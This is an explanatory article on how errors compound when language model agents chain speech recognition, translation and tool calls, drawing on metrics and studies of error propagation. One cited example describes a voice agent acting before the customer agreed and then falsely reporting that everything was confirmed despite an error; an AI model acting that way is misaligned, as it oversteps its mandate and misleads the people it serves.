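# Compounding errors when language model agents chain perception, translation and action

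## What happens between a spoken request and an agent's action?

A language model agent is software in which a large language model, a program trained to predict and produce text, selects the next step of a task and carries it out by sending commands to other software. Some agents take spoken requests, and some serve people who speak a different language from the one the agent works in. Developers often build such an agent as a cascade, a series of separate stages that each take the previous stage's output as input. Errors compound when later stages build on an earlier stage's mistake.

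*MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models under telephone conditions, describes production voice agents as usually built as a cascade. A speech recogniser transcribes the caller's words, a language model uses the transcript to choose a reply or an action, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. OpenAI's developer guide, *Voice agents*, describes this chain and two alternatives: a single voice model that takes in audio and answers in speech, and a live conversation model that delegates reasoning to a separate backend. OpenAI recommends the chain to developers who want to inspect the text between stages or replace one component without changing the others. An agent that works across languages may add a translation stage after the recogniser.

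### From sound to a changed record

In an invented example, a patient has clinic appointments on the 2nd and 12th of next month. She calls the clinic and says in Spanish, "Cancele la cita del doce" (cancel the appointment on the 12th). The clinic's agent works in English.

Her telephone sends a stream of sound that doesn't mark where words or sentences end. A component called voice activity detection estimates when she has finished speaking and cuts the stream there. It can cut in the wrong place, and Mishra and colleagues note that one sentence may then reach the language model as two or three messages.

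The speech recogniser receives the audio and gives each word sequence that could have produced it a posterior probability, which is its probability given the audio. The last word of this request is difficult because "doce" (twelve) and "dos" (two) differ in Latin American pronunciation only by a short final vowel, which can be lost on a poor line. The recogniser gives "dos" a posterior probability of 0.6 and "doce" 0.4. It then passes on the sequence it ranks highest, "cancele la cita del dos", which is called the one-best transcript. In many systems, a further step restores capital letters and punctuation, as Polák (2023) describes in *Long-form Simultaneous Speech Translation*.

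The translation component receives that string and searches for the most probable English sentence given the Spanish one. It outputs "Cancel the appointment on the 2nd", which is a correct translation of its input.

In the set-up that Mishra and colleagues modelled on production systems, the language model receives this sentence along with the conversation so far, definitions of the tools the agent may use, and the agent's operating instructions, which have a median length of about 31,000 characters across their 49 test agents. The model replies with text for the speech synthesiser, a tool call, or both. A tool call is a structured command that names a function and its arguments, in this case something like `cancel_appointment(day=2)`. *Audio2Tool* (2026), a dataset for testing spoken tool use, has the same arrangement for its cascaded systems. The recogniser Whisper produces a transcript,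 and a text model receives it along with tool definitions and instructions.

The clinic's booking system receives the call, finds an appointment on the 2nd, deletes it and returns a confirmation. The agent tells the patient, through a second translation and the speech synthesiser, that it has cancelled her appointment. Callers never see the backend, as Mishra and colleagues point out, so she can rely only on what the agent tells her. If the reply leaves out the date, she may discover the mistake only when she arrives on the 2nd.

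Every stage after the recogniser did its job. The recogniser, too, followed its rule of passing on the likeliest sequence.

### One string of text

A handoff is the passing of a result from one stage, step or agent to the next. In most cascades, the result is one string of text without scores. For example, the default response from OpenAI's recognition service contains the transcribed text and details such as the languages detected and the usage to be billed, according to the service's reference page, *Transcriptions*. Two of the models return a log probability for each token (a word or piece of a word), but only if the developer asks for it. A more detailed response format includes an average log probability for each segment of speech. No format has a field for alternative transcripts, so "doce" would not appear in any of them.

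Sperber and Paulik (2020), in *Speech Translation and the End-to-End Promise*, call this design the loosely coupled cascade and set out exactly what it leaves out. Let X be the audio, S a possible transcript and T a possible translation. A fuller calculation would choose the translation T that maximises

Σ P(T | S) × P(S | X),

where the sum runs over every transcript S that the recogniser could produce. Those are far too many to add up, so the basic cascade keeps a single S, the recogniser's top choice, and drops the rest of the sum.

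If the clinic's two readings are the only ones possible and the translator is perfect, the sum gives "the 2nd" a probability of 0.6 and "the 12th" 0.4. The fuller calculation therefore picks the same wrong date as the basic cascade. But it also reports a 40% chance that the other date is right, whereas the basic cascade passes on its date as if it were certain. An agent given the 40% figure could have asked the patient which day she meant.

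Even the full sum assumes that the transcript holds everything in the audio that matters for the translation. Sperber and Paulik give the English question "will you have cheese or jam" as a counterexample. The speaker's intonation shows whether these are the only choices or just examples. Japanese needs a different sentence for each meaning, but a plain English transcript is the same for both.

Passing on plain text still has practical advantages. Polák notes that developers can optimise each component separately, and that recognition and translation each have larger and more varied training data than direct speech translation. OpenAI notes that an application can store the transcript and run policy checks on it before the agent responds. Speech translation researchers have built systems that pass on several scored candidates, as n-best lists or lattices, but the default is to pass on only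 one.

### What can go wrong at a handoff

Three different failures can occur when one stage passes its result to the next, and the appointment case contains all of them.

A stage can introduce an error, as the recogniser did when it replaced "doce" with "dos". *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026), a study of spoken question answering, notes that a transcript error can remove or distort information the language model needs for its task. An error can also arise when the recogniser gets every word right. Sperber and Paulik describe a mismatch between recognisers that produce unpunctuated text and translation systems trained on written sentences. If the patient says "No, cancele la cita" (no, cancel the appointment) and the recogniser omits the comma, the text reads "No cancele la cita" (don't cancel the appointment).

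A later stage can keep an inherited error or enlarge it. The clinic's translator kept the wrong date, and the patient lost an appointment when the booking system acted on it. Mishra and colleagues open their paper with a worse call. A customer wants to move a delivery, and the recogniser gets one digit of the tracking number wrong. The language model calls the right function, but with the wrong number and before the customer has agreed to the new date. The courier's system returns an error, but the agent tells the customer that everything is confirmed. The error message was a chance to catch the bad digit, and the false confirmation left the customer worse informed than before. The clinic's agent had no such chance, because the patient did have an appointment on the 2nd and the booking system returned no error.

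The cascade can also lose the recogniser's uncertainty about a result, whether or not the result is wrong. If the patient had actually said "dos", the cascade would have discarded the same 0.6 score and cancelled the right appointment, and nobody looking at the outcome would have found a fault. A more accurate recogniser would introduce fewer errors, but the agent still couldn't tell the recogniser's confident readings from its doubtful ones, so it couldn't use the transcript's scores to decide whether to act or ask first.

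A test must be designed carefully to show which stage caused an error. *Audio2Tool* includes an oracle run, in which the language model receives the correct text of each request instead of Whisper's transcript. Comparing the two sets of results shows how much recognition errors lower the model's score. Mishra and colleagues use no audio. They deliberately corrupt the text of selected caller turns and store both the intended and corrupted versions, so that a grader can tell a garbled word from a mistake by the model.

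### Scanned pages and screens

Speech is only one possible input to such a chain. An agent that processes scanned letters may depend on a text recognition program, and if that program misreads "12" because the "1" is faint, the agent can end up with the same wrong appointment. A computer-use agent, which operates ordinary software by reading the screen, clicking and typing, must first turn an image of the screen into a description of its buttons and fields. If it misreads a label and clicks the wrong button, the next screen it reads already reflects the mistake.

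In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) survey methods for estimating when an agent is likely to be wrong. They treat agents that work from images or operate computers as perception-heavy settings. They list accumulated uncertainty as a separate source from ambiguous requests and unreliable tools, and give the example of an early parsing error that carries over into later steps.

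### The first speech translation cascades

Engineers met these problems in speech translation long before language model agents existed. Research began in earnest in the late 1980s and early 1990s, according to *Spoken Language Translation* (Waibel and Fügen, 2008), and systems typically joined a recogniser, a translator and a synthesiser that separate fields had developed independently. Many early translators relied on a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence and needed well-formed input. *A Speech Driven Language Translation System* (Stentiford and Steer, 1987) called many of these parsers "extremely fragile", since a single deviating word was enough for a rejection. It described a British Telecom system that avoided parsing by looking for 100 keywords and choosing the closest match among some 400 stored business phrases. This generally worked even when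 the recogniser got up to half the words wrong, but users could say only what was in the phrasebook. A year later, *Representation and computation of units of translation for Machine Interpretation* (Boitet, 1988) proposed a weighted lattice as the basic representation of a unit of translation.

In *JANUS* (1991), Waibel, Jain and colleagues presented a system that translated conversations about registering for a conference, and found that recognition errors were the main cause of wrong translations. In a second paper on the system, Waibel and colleagues compared two parsers on the recogniser's single best transcript. The system translated 70% of utterances correctly with a strict, hand-written grammar and 77% with a neural network parser, because the network could often make an acceptable analysis of a faulty transcript that the grammar rejected. The risk is that a flexible parser, like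 a modern language model, may produce a plausible reading of text that nobody said, whereas rejecting the sentence at least stops the chain.

### How researchers measure the stages

Researchers usually score each stage with its own measure. The table applies the five most important of these measures to the appointment case or to a recogniser like the clinic's.

| Measure | What it computes | Example |
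|---|---|---|
| Word error rate (WER) | Substituted, deleted and inserted words, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript | "Cancele la cita del dos" for "Cancele la cita del doce": one wrong word in five, or 20% |
| BLEU | Overlap with a reference translation in word sequences, usually of one to four words, with a penalty for short output; higher is better, up to 100 | "Cancel the appointment on the 2nd" against "Cancel the appointment on the 12th": about 76 |
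| Translation edit rate (TER) | Edits needed to turn a translation into the reference, relative to the reference's length; lower is better | The same pair: one edit for six words, or 17% |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and the observed frequency of being right | Of 100 words with a stated probability of 0.6, about 60 are correct |
| AUROC | Probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one; 0.5 is chance | In 80 of 100 such pairs the correct transcript has the higher score: 0.8 |

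WER, BLEU and TER count words without regard to what depends on them. "Cancel my appointment for the 12th" would serve the patient well, yet its TER against the same reference is 33%. Its basic BLEU score is zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference, though researchers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, where such accidents matter less. BLEU also depends on which reference is used. The clinic's translation scores 76 against what the patient said but 100 against a correct translation of the faulty transcript, so a team that tests its translator only on the text it receives will miss the error.

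Scores for tool calls come closer to measuring the effect on the caller. *Audio2Tool* reports tool accuracy, which measures only whether the model named the right function, and exact match, which also requires every argument to be right. The clinic's agent passes on tool accuracy but fails on exact match. Six of the seven models that Mishra and colleagues tested were within 6.4 points of one another in selecting the right tool, but their overall scores spanned 24.4 points, and wrong argument values were among the main reasons. OpenAI recommends testing a booking assistant by listening to the confirmation and checking that the correct appointment was saved.

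Calibration and AUROC measure the quality of the confidence scores themselves, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other. Lin and colleagues point out that a constant score can be perfectly calibrated. A recogniser that gave every word a score of 0.6 and was right 60% of the time would be an example, but its score would not help pick out the doubtful words, and its AUROC would be 0.5. A well-calibrated reading can also be unsafe to act on. If the clinic's recogniser is well calibrated and the agent acts on 100 readings like "dos", each with a probability of 0.6, the agent will have the wrong date in about 40 of them.

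## Do the error rates of the steps simply multiply?

The familiar rule of multiplying the steps' success rates is valid only under assumptions that often don't hold for agents. If the clinic's recogniser is right for 95% of requests, its translator for 90% and its language model for 90%, the rule gives 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.77. Nearly one request in four would fail, although no stage fails on more than one in ten. By the same rule, an agent that needs 20 steps and succeeds at each 98% of the time would finish about 67% of its tasks (0.98 to the 20th power).

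*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the rule to calculate how long a task a model can complete. If every step succeeds with probability p, the chance of a flawless run falls to s after about ln(s) / ln(p) steps. It drops below one half at 35 steps for a model that is 98% accurate per step, at 69 steps for 99% and at 693 steps for 99.9%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete, so a small gain in per-step accuracy can matter a great deal in a long task.

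The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step and doesn't depend on what happened at other steps. It also assumes that the model never corrects itself, so one error ruins the task. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only for illustration, and their experiments show that accuracy changes during a task.

### When steps succeed and fail together

Two steps are dependent if the outcome of one changes the odds for the other. A cascade has many sources of dependence. A rare surname may defeat both the recogniser and the translator, and a garbled transcript makes a good translation less likely. For two steps, Lin and colleagues give the exact chance that both succeed:

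P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of all runs in which each step succeeds, and ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. The correlation is zero if the steps are independent and positive if they tend to succeed or fail together. With both rates at 0.9 and a correlation of 0.5, the share of runs in which both steps succeed is 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.855, whereas the product rule gives 0.81. A correlation of 0.5 is strong in this case, because the second step succeeds 95% of the time when the first succeeds and only 45% of the time when it fails.

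Dependence between steps can change the overall success rate only within limits. Two steps that each succeed 90% of the time will both succeed in at least 80% of runs, if they never fail together, and at most 90%, if they always do. For the 20 steps at 98%, the range is 60% to 98%. The product rule gives 67%, so dependence could raise the true rate by up to 31 percentage points but lower it by at most 7.

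A product does give the exact answer if it uses the right rates. Let q₂ be the success rate of the second step among runs in which the first succeeded, q₃ the rate of the third step among runs in which the first two succeeded, and so on. The chance that all T steps succeed is then

R = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T,

whatever the dependence between them. In the example, this is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The ordinary product rule goes wrong because it uses the second step's average over all runs, including those in which the first step had already failed.

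Whether a team can multiply its components' scores therefore depends on how it measured them. A translator's score on correct transcripts is close to q₂, so multiplying it by the recogniser's score is reasonable. A translator scored inside the running cascade, against what callers actually said, has a lower score because that score already includes the effect of the recogniser's mistakes. Multiplying it by the recogniser's score counts those mistakes twice. Even the score on correct transcripts only approximates q₂, since the requests that a recogniser gets right may also be easier to translate.

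Correlations between pairs of steps don't settle the matter for longer chains. Lin and colleagues instead use the correlation between a step's success and a clean record up to that point, which they call prefix coupling. If R is now the chance of a clean record before step k, the gap between the rates is

q_k − p_k = ρ_k × √(p_k(1 − p_k)) × √((1 − R) / R).

The last factor is 0.33 when 90% of runs are still clean, 1 when half are, and 2 when a fifth are. A weak correlation that hardly matters in a three-stage cascade can therefore cause a large error in a prediction about 50 steps.

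### Why calibrated steps can give a wrong product

An agent could try to estimate its chance of success by multiplying the confidence it reports at each step. Lin and colleagues use the example of a coin to prove that this estimate can be wrong even if the confidence at every step is perfectly calibrated.

Multiplying an agent's confidence at each step can underestimate or overestimate the chance that all steps succeed, even when each confidence is calibrated. Suppose that a single toss of a fair coin decides the outcome of two steps, and that each step succeeds half the time. An agent that reports a confidence of 0.5 at each step is calibrated, and the product of its confidences is 0.25. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, both succeed in half of all runs, so the product is too low. If the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, they never both succeed,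 so the product is too high.

When an error in one step causes errors in later steps, failures cluster in the same runs and more of the other runs are error-free, as in the version where both steps depend on heads. The product of the steps' true success rates therefore underestimates how often whole runs succeed. People often expect the opposite, that an agent whose errors cause further errors must do worse than the product rule predicts, but the further errors occur mostly in runs that have already gone wrong.

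If an agent's predicted success rate turns out to be far too high, positive dependence can't be the explanation. A more likely cause is that the rates that went into the product were too high. Lin and colleagues separate the two effects:

predicted − actual = (product of reported confidences − product of true success rates) − (actual − product of true success rates)

The first bracket measures overconfidence, and the second measures dependence. Positive dependence makes the second bracket positive, which brings the prediction closer to the truth.

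### How much dependence agents show

Lin and colleagues measured both effects by giving the language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct chains of four unrelated questions. The questions were either school mathematics problems or trivia, and the model answered them either in one shared conversation or separately. Each of the four conditions had 150 chains. The predicted rate in the table is the average accuracy raised to the fourth power.

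| Condition | Accuracy per question | Predicted rate of four correct answers | Actual rate | Correlation between errors (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, shared conversation | 78% | 37% | 42% | 0.089 (0.023 to 0.159) |
| Mathematics, separate | 79% | 39% | 38% | 0.000 (−0.072 to 0.086) |
| Trivia, shared conversation | 74% | 30% | 29% | 0.001 (−0.069 to 0.086) |
| Trivia, separate | 73% | 28% | 29% | 0.019 (−0.056 to 0.095) |

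Only mathematics in a shared conversation shows a positive correlation, and one weak result among four tests could be chance. The experiment also removed most of the ways errors spread, because no question relied on an earlier answer. The product rule works well here because the steps were close to independent.

In the same condition, overconfidence had a much larger effect than dependence between the steps. The product of the model's reported confidences averaged 0.840, so it in effect predicted that 84% of its chains would be fully correct, but only 42% were. The product of its true success rates was 0.372, so overconfidence raised the prediction by 46.8 percentage points, while dependence made the actual rate 4.8 points higher than that product.

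An agent that acts, sees the result and acts again has more chances to pass on an error. Lin and colleagues tested two small open models as agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household, with a limit of 50 steps per run. Qwen3.5-9B completed 512 runs and Llama-3.1-8B completed 416. The simulator's built-in planner can list the actions still needed to reach the goal, and a step counted as correct if it didn't make this list longer.

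For Qwen, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gives 0.490, but the measured chance of 20 correct steps in a row was 0.622. At 50 steps, the product was 0.139, about half the measured chance of 0.274.

Part of this dependence arises because some household tasks are harder than others, and a hard task makes every step in the run more likely to fail. To separate this effect from errors that spread between steps, Lin and colleagues ran the same tasks several times and compared only the repeats of each task. Qwen's prefix coupling was 0.079 across all runs and 0.035 within tasks. The within-task value is small but still positive, and it is better evidence that one wrong step leads to another.

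### What counts as a successful step

The size of that remainder depends heavily on the definition of a correct step. Lin and colleagues tried three:

| A step counts as successful if | Prefix coupling, Qwen3.5-9B (95% interval) | Prefix coupling, Llama-3.1-8B (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| the remaining plan gets no longer | 0.035 (0.002 to 0.067) | 0.021 (−0.006 to 0.047) |
| the simulator permits the action | 0.178 (0.123 to 0.236) | 0.267 (0.202 to 0.329) |
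| the remaining plan gets shorter | 0.395 (0.304 to 0.478) | 0.265 (0.119 to 0.404) |

All six estimates are positive, but Llama's lowest can't be distinguished from zero. About 96% of steps pass the most lenient test, so there are few failures to correlate. Both models show clear dependence under the stricter definitions. A coefficient for how much errors compound therefore means little without the definition used to calculate it.

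The clinic's translator raises the same problem. It succeeded if its job was to translate its input, but failed if its job was to convey what the patient said. Suppose the recogniser is right for 90% of requests, the translator handles 90% of its inputs correctly whether or not they contain errors, and a wrong transcript always leads to a wrong date. Under the first definition, the translator's success rate is 90%, and the product rule correctly gives 81% for the two stages. Under the second, the translator's success rate is already 81% because it includes the recogniser's errors. Multiplying it by the recogniser's 90% counts those errors twice and gives 73%, which is too low.

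Lin and colleagues discuss another definition, under which a step succeeds if the run can still end well after it. This rules out the coin example in which the product was too high. If success at the first step guarantees failure at the second, the run could never have ended well, so the first step never counts as a success and a confidence of 0.5 is no longer calibrated. The product of the average rates can still be too low. A run that can no longer end well stays that way, so the success rate at the last step is already that of the whole task, and multiplying it by the earlier rates can only lower it. The definition is also hard to apply while an agent is working, because it requires knowing whether the run can still succeed, which is the original problem.

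### When a later step repairs an error

The product rule treats every error as final, but a later stage can sometimes correct what it receives. Suppose that the first step is right with probability p₁, that the second is right with probability p₂ when its input is right, and that it corrects a share r of the errors it inherits. The chance that the final result is right is then

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)r.

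With both rates at 0.9 and r at 0.3, this gives 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84.

Repair matters much more in long chains because each later step has another chance to correct an old error. For the agent with 20 steps and 98% accuracy per step, repairing 5% of inherited errors at each step raises the chance of a correct final result from 67% to 78%. If each step repairs 30%, the chance levels off at about 94%, however long the chain becomes. These figures assume that every error stays repairable and that repair has no downsides.

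The value of r depends on the information available to a later stage. At the clinic it was effectively zero, because the patient did have an appointment on the 2nd.

There are few measured values of r. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on agents that carry out long tasks, describes a comparison of three models that tried to correct their own reasoning without outside help. GPT-3.5 answered 66% of questions correctly at first and corrected 26.8% of its errors. The strongest model answered 94% correctly at first but corrected only 16.7% of its errors. One proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer errors, but these lie deeper in the reasoning. With these values of r, the overall success rate in the example with two steps at 0.9 would be 0.837 and 0.827, respectively. The comparison only covers a model's own errors, and a language model may be better or worse at correcting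 a recogniser's errors. Attempted corrections can also spoil correct results, which lowers p₂.

An agent must also recover from an error early enough to finish the task. In ALFWorld, Qwen made its first error about a third of the way through a run on average, and Llama about a fifth. In roughly 60% of these runs, the agent later regained its earlier progress, as measured by the length of the remaining plan. Yet Qwen completed the task in only 10% of the runs that contained an error, and Llama in 8%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the agents using up their step budget while undoing the damage. Hard tasks probably also explain some of the failures, since they cause both more errors and more unfinished runs.

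Some errors can't be undone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) models this with three states: clean, contaminated and irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. Over 100 steps, about 10% of runs avoid permanent failure if contaminated runs never recover, compared with about 60% if they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that catching errors early can make an agent much less likely to fail permanently, even if it makes just as many errors.

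Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs of six systems in which several agents work together, and used a language model to trace each failure to its origin. The typical error entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in most of those runs no agent acted on it. Some agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. These results suggest that many failed runs contained the information needed for a repair. They don't show that r is zero in such systems, because the sample contains only failures, and runs in which an agent repaired the error would often have succeeded.

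### Does the error rate stay the same over a long task?

Researchers have tried to answer this by comparing agents' success rates on tasks of different lengths. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, measured task length by how long a human takes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that a constant failure rate per minute of human work could explain their results. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord has since changed position, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes his later conclusion that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

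Zhao shows that success rates by task length can't establish such a decline, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with 99% accuracy per step, and half are hard, with 90%, and that accuracy stays constant within each task. The average success rate is then 63% for tasks of 10 steps and 47% for tasks of 20. If every task had the same constant failure rate, 63% at 10 steps would imply 39% at 20, so the agent seems to become more reliable as it goes. This happens because more of the hard tasks fail early, which leaves mostly easy ones among the runs still going.

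Some evidence suggests that real tasks are mixed in this way. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of data from METR, which evaluates AI models. In 83% of cases, one model's repeated attempts at one task either all succeeded or all failed, whereas about 60% would be expected if the attempts were independent. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed half the time is four to six times the length at which they succeed 80% of the time. With a single constant failure rate, it would be only about three times as long.

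A direct test has to compare the same steps in tasks of different lengths. Zhao gave two open reasoning models chains of simple calculations in which each result feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B worked on each of 100 chains eight times as a 24-step task and eight times as the first half of a 48-step task. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task but in 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Three further experiments on new chains, one with the larger model gpt-oss-20b, found a difference in the same direction.

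Most of the drop for Qwen came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Asking for more results had little effect when the lists were the same length. Accuracy on a short test can therefore overstate how well a model will do the same steps within a longer job. This may apply to agents that carry pages of instructions and conversation. However, the task is artificial, and both models are small by current standards.

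*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found a similar pattern within long runs. Average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last, and agents rarely recovered after their first error. Unlike Zhao's experiment, this comparison can't rule out that the later steps were harder in themselves.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models in 23,392 runs and reports that success often fell faster than the product rule predicts. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, which implies about 33% for tasks four times as long, but it completed only 22.2%. The paper attributes the gap to positively correlated errors, since agents tend to persist in a mistake. The algebra above doesn't support that explanation. If one error ruins a task, further errors make no difference. If agents can repair errors, persistence only reduces a benefit that the product rule already leaves out.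 Success can fall below the prediction only if steps are less reliable in long tasks even before any error has occurred, which is what Zhao observed. Average success across all ten models was higher than the product rule predicts, falling from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones rather than to about 34%.

### Do models make more errors after seeing their own?

Persistence in error is real, even if it can't explain that gap. Sinha and colleagues tested it with a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. The model receives a list of words with a number for each, and at every turn it must look up one word and add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models they tried were almost perfect on the first turn. But even for the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B answering without reasoning first, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant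 accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that low.

To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the model's earlier answers. With only correct answers in the record, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the text. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as they replaced more of the correct answers with wrong ones, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled the long text almost perfectly when the record was correct, but wrong answers in it still made them less accurate.

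Because Sinha and colleagues chose the errors themselves, the difficulty of the task can't explain the result. Evidence from ordinary agent runs is weaker on this point. Wang and colleagues cite figures showing that edits by SWE-agent, a system that edits software, eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Part of that difference may reflect harder edits.

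Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that these models didn't refer back to their earlier answers. They also found that removing old turns from the record helped models that don't reason first. Zhao's models reasoned first but still lost accuracy in longer tasks, so reasoning doesn't remove the effect of a longer input.

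A voice agent often can't discard its history because it still needs names, dates and corrections from the caller's earlier turns. That history may contain both the recogniser's errors and the model's own. Sinha and colleagues planted errors only in the model's answers, so their experiment doesn't show whether reasoning protects an agent equally well against errors in its record of what the caller said.

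## Which recognition errors do the most harm?

An error in a negation, a number or a name is far more likely to make an agent do the wrong thing than an error in a word such as "the", but word error rate counts every wrong word equally. If the clinic's recogniser had turned "la cita" (the appointment) into "una cita" (an appointment), one word in five would have been wrong, just as when it turned "doce" into "dos". But the agent would probably still have cancelled the right appointment.

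Some recognition errors do more harm than others. Speech translation researchers studied this before anyone measured it in agents, and their results differ from the later ones.

### Eight recognisers and one translator

Ruiz and Federico (2014), in *Assessing the Impact of Speech Recognition Errors on Machine Translation Quality*, used one English-French system to translate transcripts of English TED talks from eight research groups' speech recognisers. The system was a phrase-based statistical translator, which builds a sentence from short word sequences it has seen translated before. The test covered 580 utterances, for a total of 4,640 transcripts. Ruiz and Federico measured each translation's translation edit rate (TER) against seven translations that professionals had produced by correcting machine output. They also translated the correct transcripts for comparison. They placed punctuation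 as close as possible to its position in the correct transcript, so their results don't include the harm caused by missing punctuation.

TER was 21.3% on the correct transcripts and between 27.8% and 33.0% on the recognisers' transcripts. The eight recognisers had WERs between 9.2% and 16.6%, and ranking them by WER or by TER gives the same order. WER is therefore a good guide to which recogniser will lead to better translations on average.

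WER is a much poorer guide to the translation quality of a single utterance. For the most accurate recogniser, WER explained about 37% of the variance in TER. Two of its transcripts had a WER of 20%, but TER was 46.7% for the five-word utterance and 28.4% for the 25-word one.

WER does not fully predict TER, partly because some sentences are hard to translate even from a perfect transcript, and WER was unrelated to this difficulty. Ruiz and Federico therefore also looked at ΔTER, the increase in TER over the translation of the correct transcript. Among utterances of 9 to 22 words, WER had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.67 with TER and 0.76 to 0.78 with ΔTER, so it explained roughly 40–45% of the variance in TER and 57–61% in ΔTER. Much of what WER failed to predict was due to the sentences themselves rather than to the kinds of errors in them.

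### Substitutions, deletions and insertions

To test whether the kind of error matters, Ruiz and Federico fitted a regression that allows for differences between utterances:

ΔTER = β₀ + β_S × S/L + β_D × D/L + β_I × I/L + u

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, L is the length of the correct transcript, and u is an adjustment for each utterance. Each β is the number of points TER rises when that type of error increases by one percentage point. WER in effect weights all three types equally, and their βs were nearly equal, at 0.65 for substitutions and 0.60 each for deletions and insertions. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.062).

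Substitutions and deletions also had a small but statistically clear interaction. In a refined model, a transcript with 10% of its words substituted has a TER about 7.5 points higher than a correct one. If another 5% of the words are missing, the increase is 10.5 points, slightly less than the 10.9 points from adding the separate effects. This may be because a second error does less harm in a phrase that already contains one.

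The type of word mattered somewhat more. Replacing a function word, such as an article or preposition, added 0.72 points of TER per percentage point of errors, compared with 0.61 for a content word. Deleting a function word, however, added less than deleting a content word (0.55 points compared with 0.63). Ruiz and Federico suggest that a recogniser often replaces a function word with one of a different grammatical class, such as a preposition with an article, which would break up the longer phrases that the translator relied on.

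These values all lie between 0.55 and 0.72, so the kind of error with the largest effect added only about 30% more than the kind with the smallest. However, an error that makes a sentence ungrammatical can require more edits than one that reverses its meaning.

### Do neural translators behave differently?

Neural networks have since replaced phrase-based systems. *PiDA* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the regression with a neural translator from Vietnamese to English, using about 3,000 recorded sentences and two recognisers with word error rates of 8.6% and 15.3%. It also sorted substitutions by how the wrong word differed in sound from the right one.

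| Type of error | Points of TER added per percentage point of errors |
|---|---|
| Deleted word | 1.34 |
| Inserted word | 1.28 |
| Wrong vowel | 0.98 |
| Wrong tone | 0.79 |
| Wrong consonant | 0.72 |
| Foreign word written as Vietnamese syllables | 0.59 |
| Word that sounds unrelated | 0.23 (not significant) |

Deletions and insertions did the most damage here, whereas substitutions did slightly more damage than either in the 2014 experiment. The differences between error types were also larger here. But the language, the translator and the reference translations all changed between the two experiments, so the results don't show that neural translation is the cause.

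Confusing words that sound similar can be damaging because these errors tend to produce real words that fit into the sentence. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, the recogniser mistook "ít" (little) for "ích" (useful). The translator then turned a phrase about breaking apart with little or no effect into "break up usefully or without effect".

Peters and Martins (2024) found in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* that recent multilingual translators and large language models are far more robust to spelling errors and similar noise than earlier neural systems, even when they do equally well on clean text. This robustness may not carry over fully to speech, because a misspelling often still resembles the intended word, whereas a recogniser's mistake is usually a correctly spelled word with another meaning. *Simultaneous Machine Translation with Large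 Language Models* (2023) gives some evidence that it carries over at least partly, since a large language model scored well above dedicated neural translators on real transcripts with an average WER of 17% in nine language pairs.

A translator can improve on clean text without improving as much on faulty transcripts. When Nguyen and colleagues trained their translator further on correct sentence pairs, its BLEU score rose by 5.0 points on correct transcripts but by only 0.3 on transcripts from the weaker of two recognisers. After this training, recognition errors lowered its score by 6.8 points with the better recogniser and 10.6 with the weaker one. Adding training sentences with artificial sound-alike errors recovered 2.0 points with the better recogniser and 0.8 with the weaker one.

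### Errors that change what a listener would do

In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) asked two clinicians to compare 298 faulty transcripts of patients' utterances with the correct text. The utterances came from mock consultations with a general practitioner and from real calls in which a language model agent followed up with patients after cataract surgery. The clinicians judged whether each error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition and, if so, whether the clinical impact was minimal or significant.

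Most of the errors had no impact. WER correlated poorly with the clinicians' ratings, as did other measures, including some that use neural networks to compare meaning. Ellis and colleagues give the example of a recogniser that turns "there is some extra bleeding" into "there isn't some extra bleeding". The two clinicians initially gave the same rating to 79% of the utterances and disagreed mostly about whether an impact was minimal or absent. Because the ratings depend partly on judgement, no automatic measure could match them perfectly.

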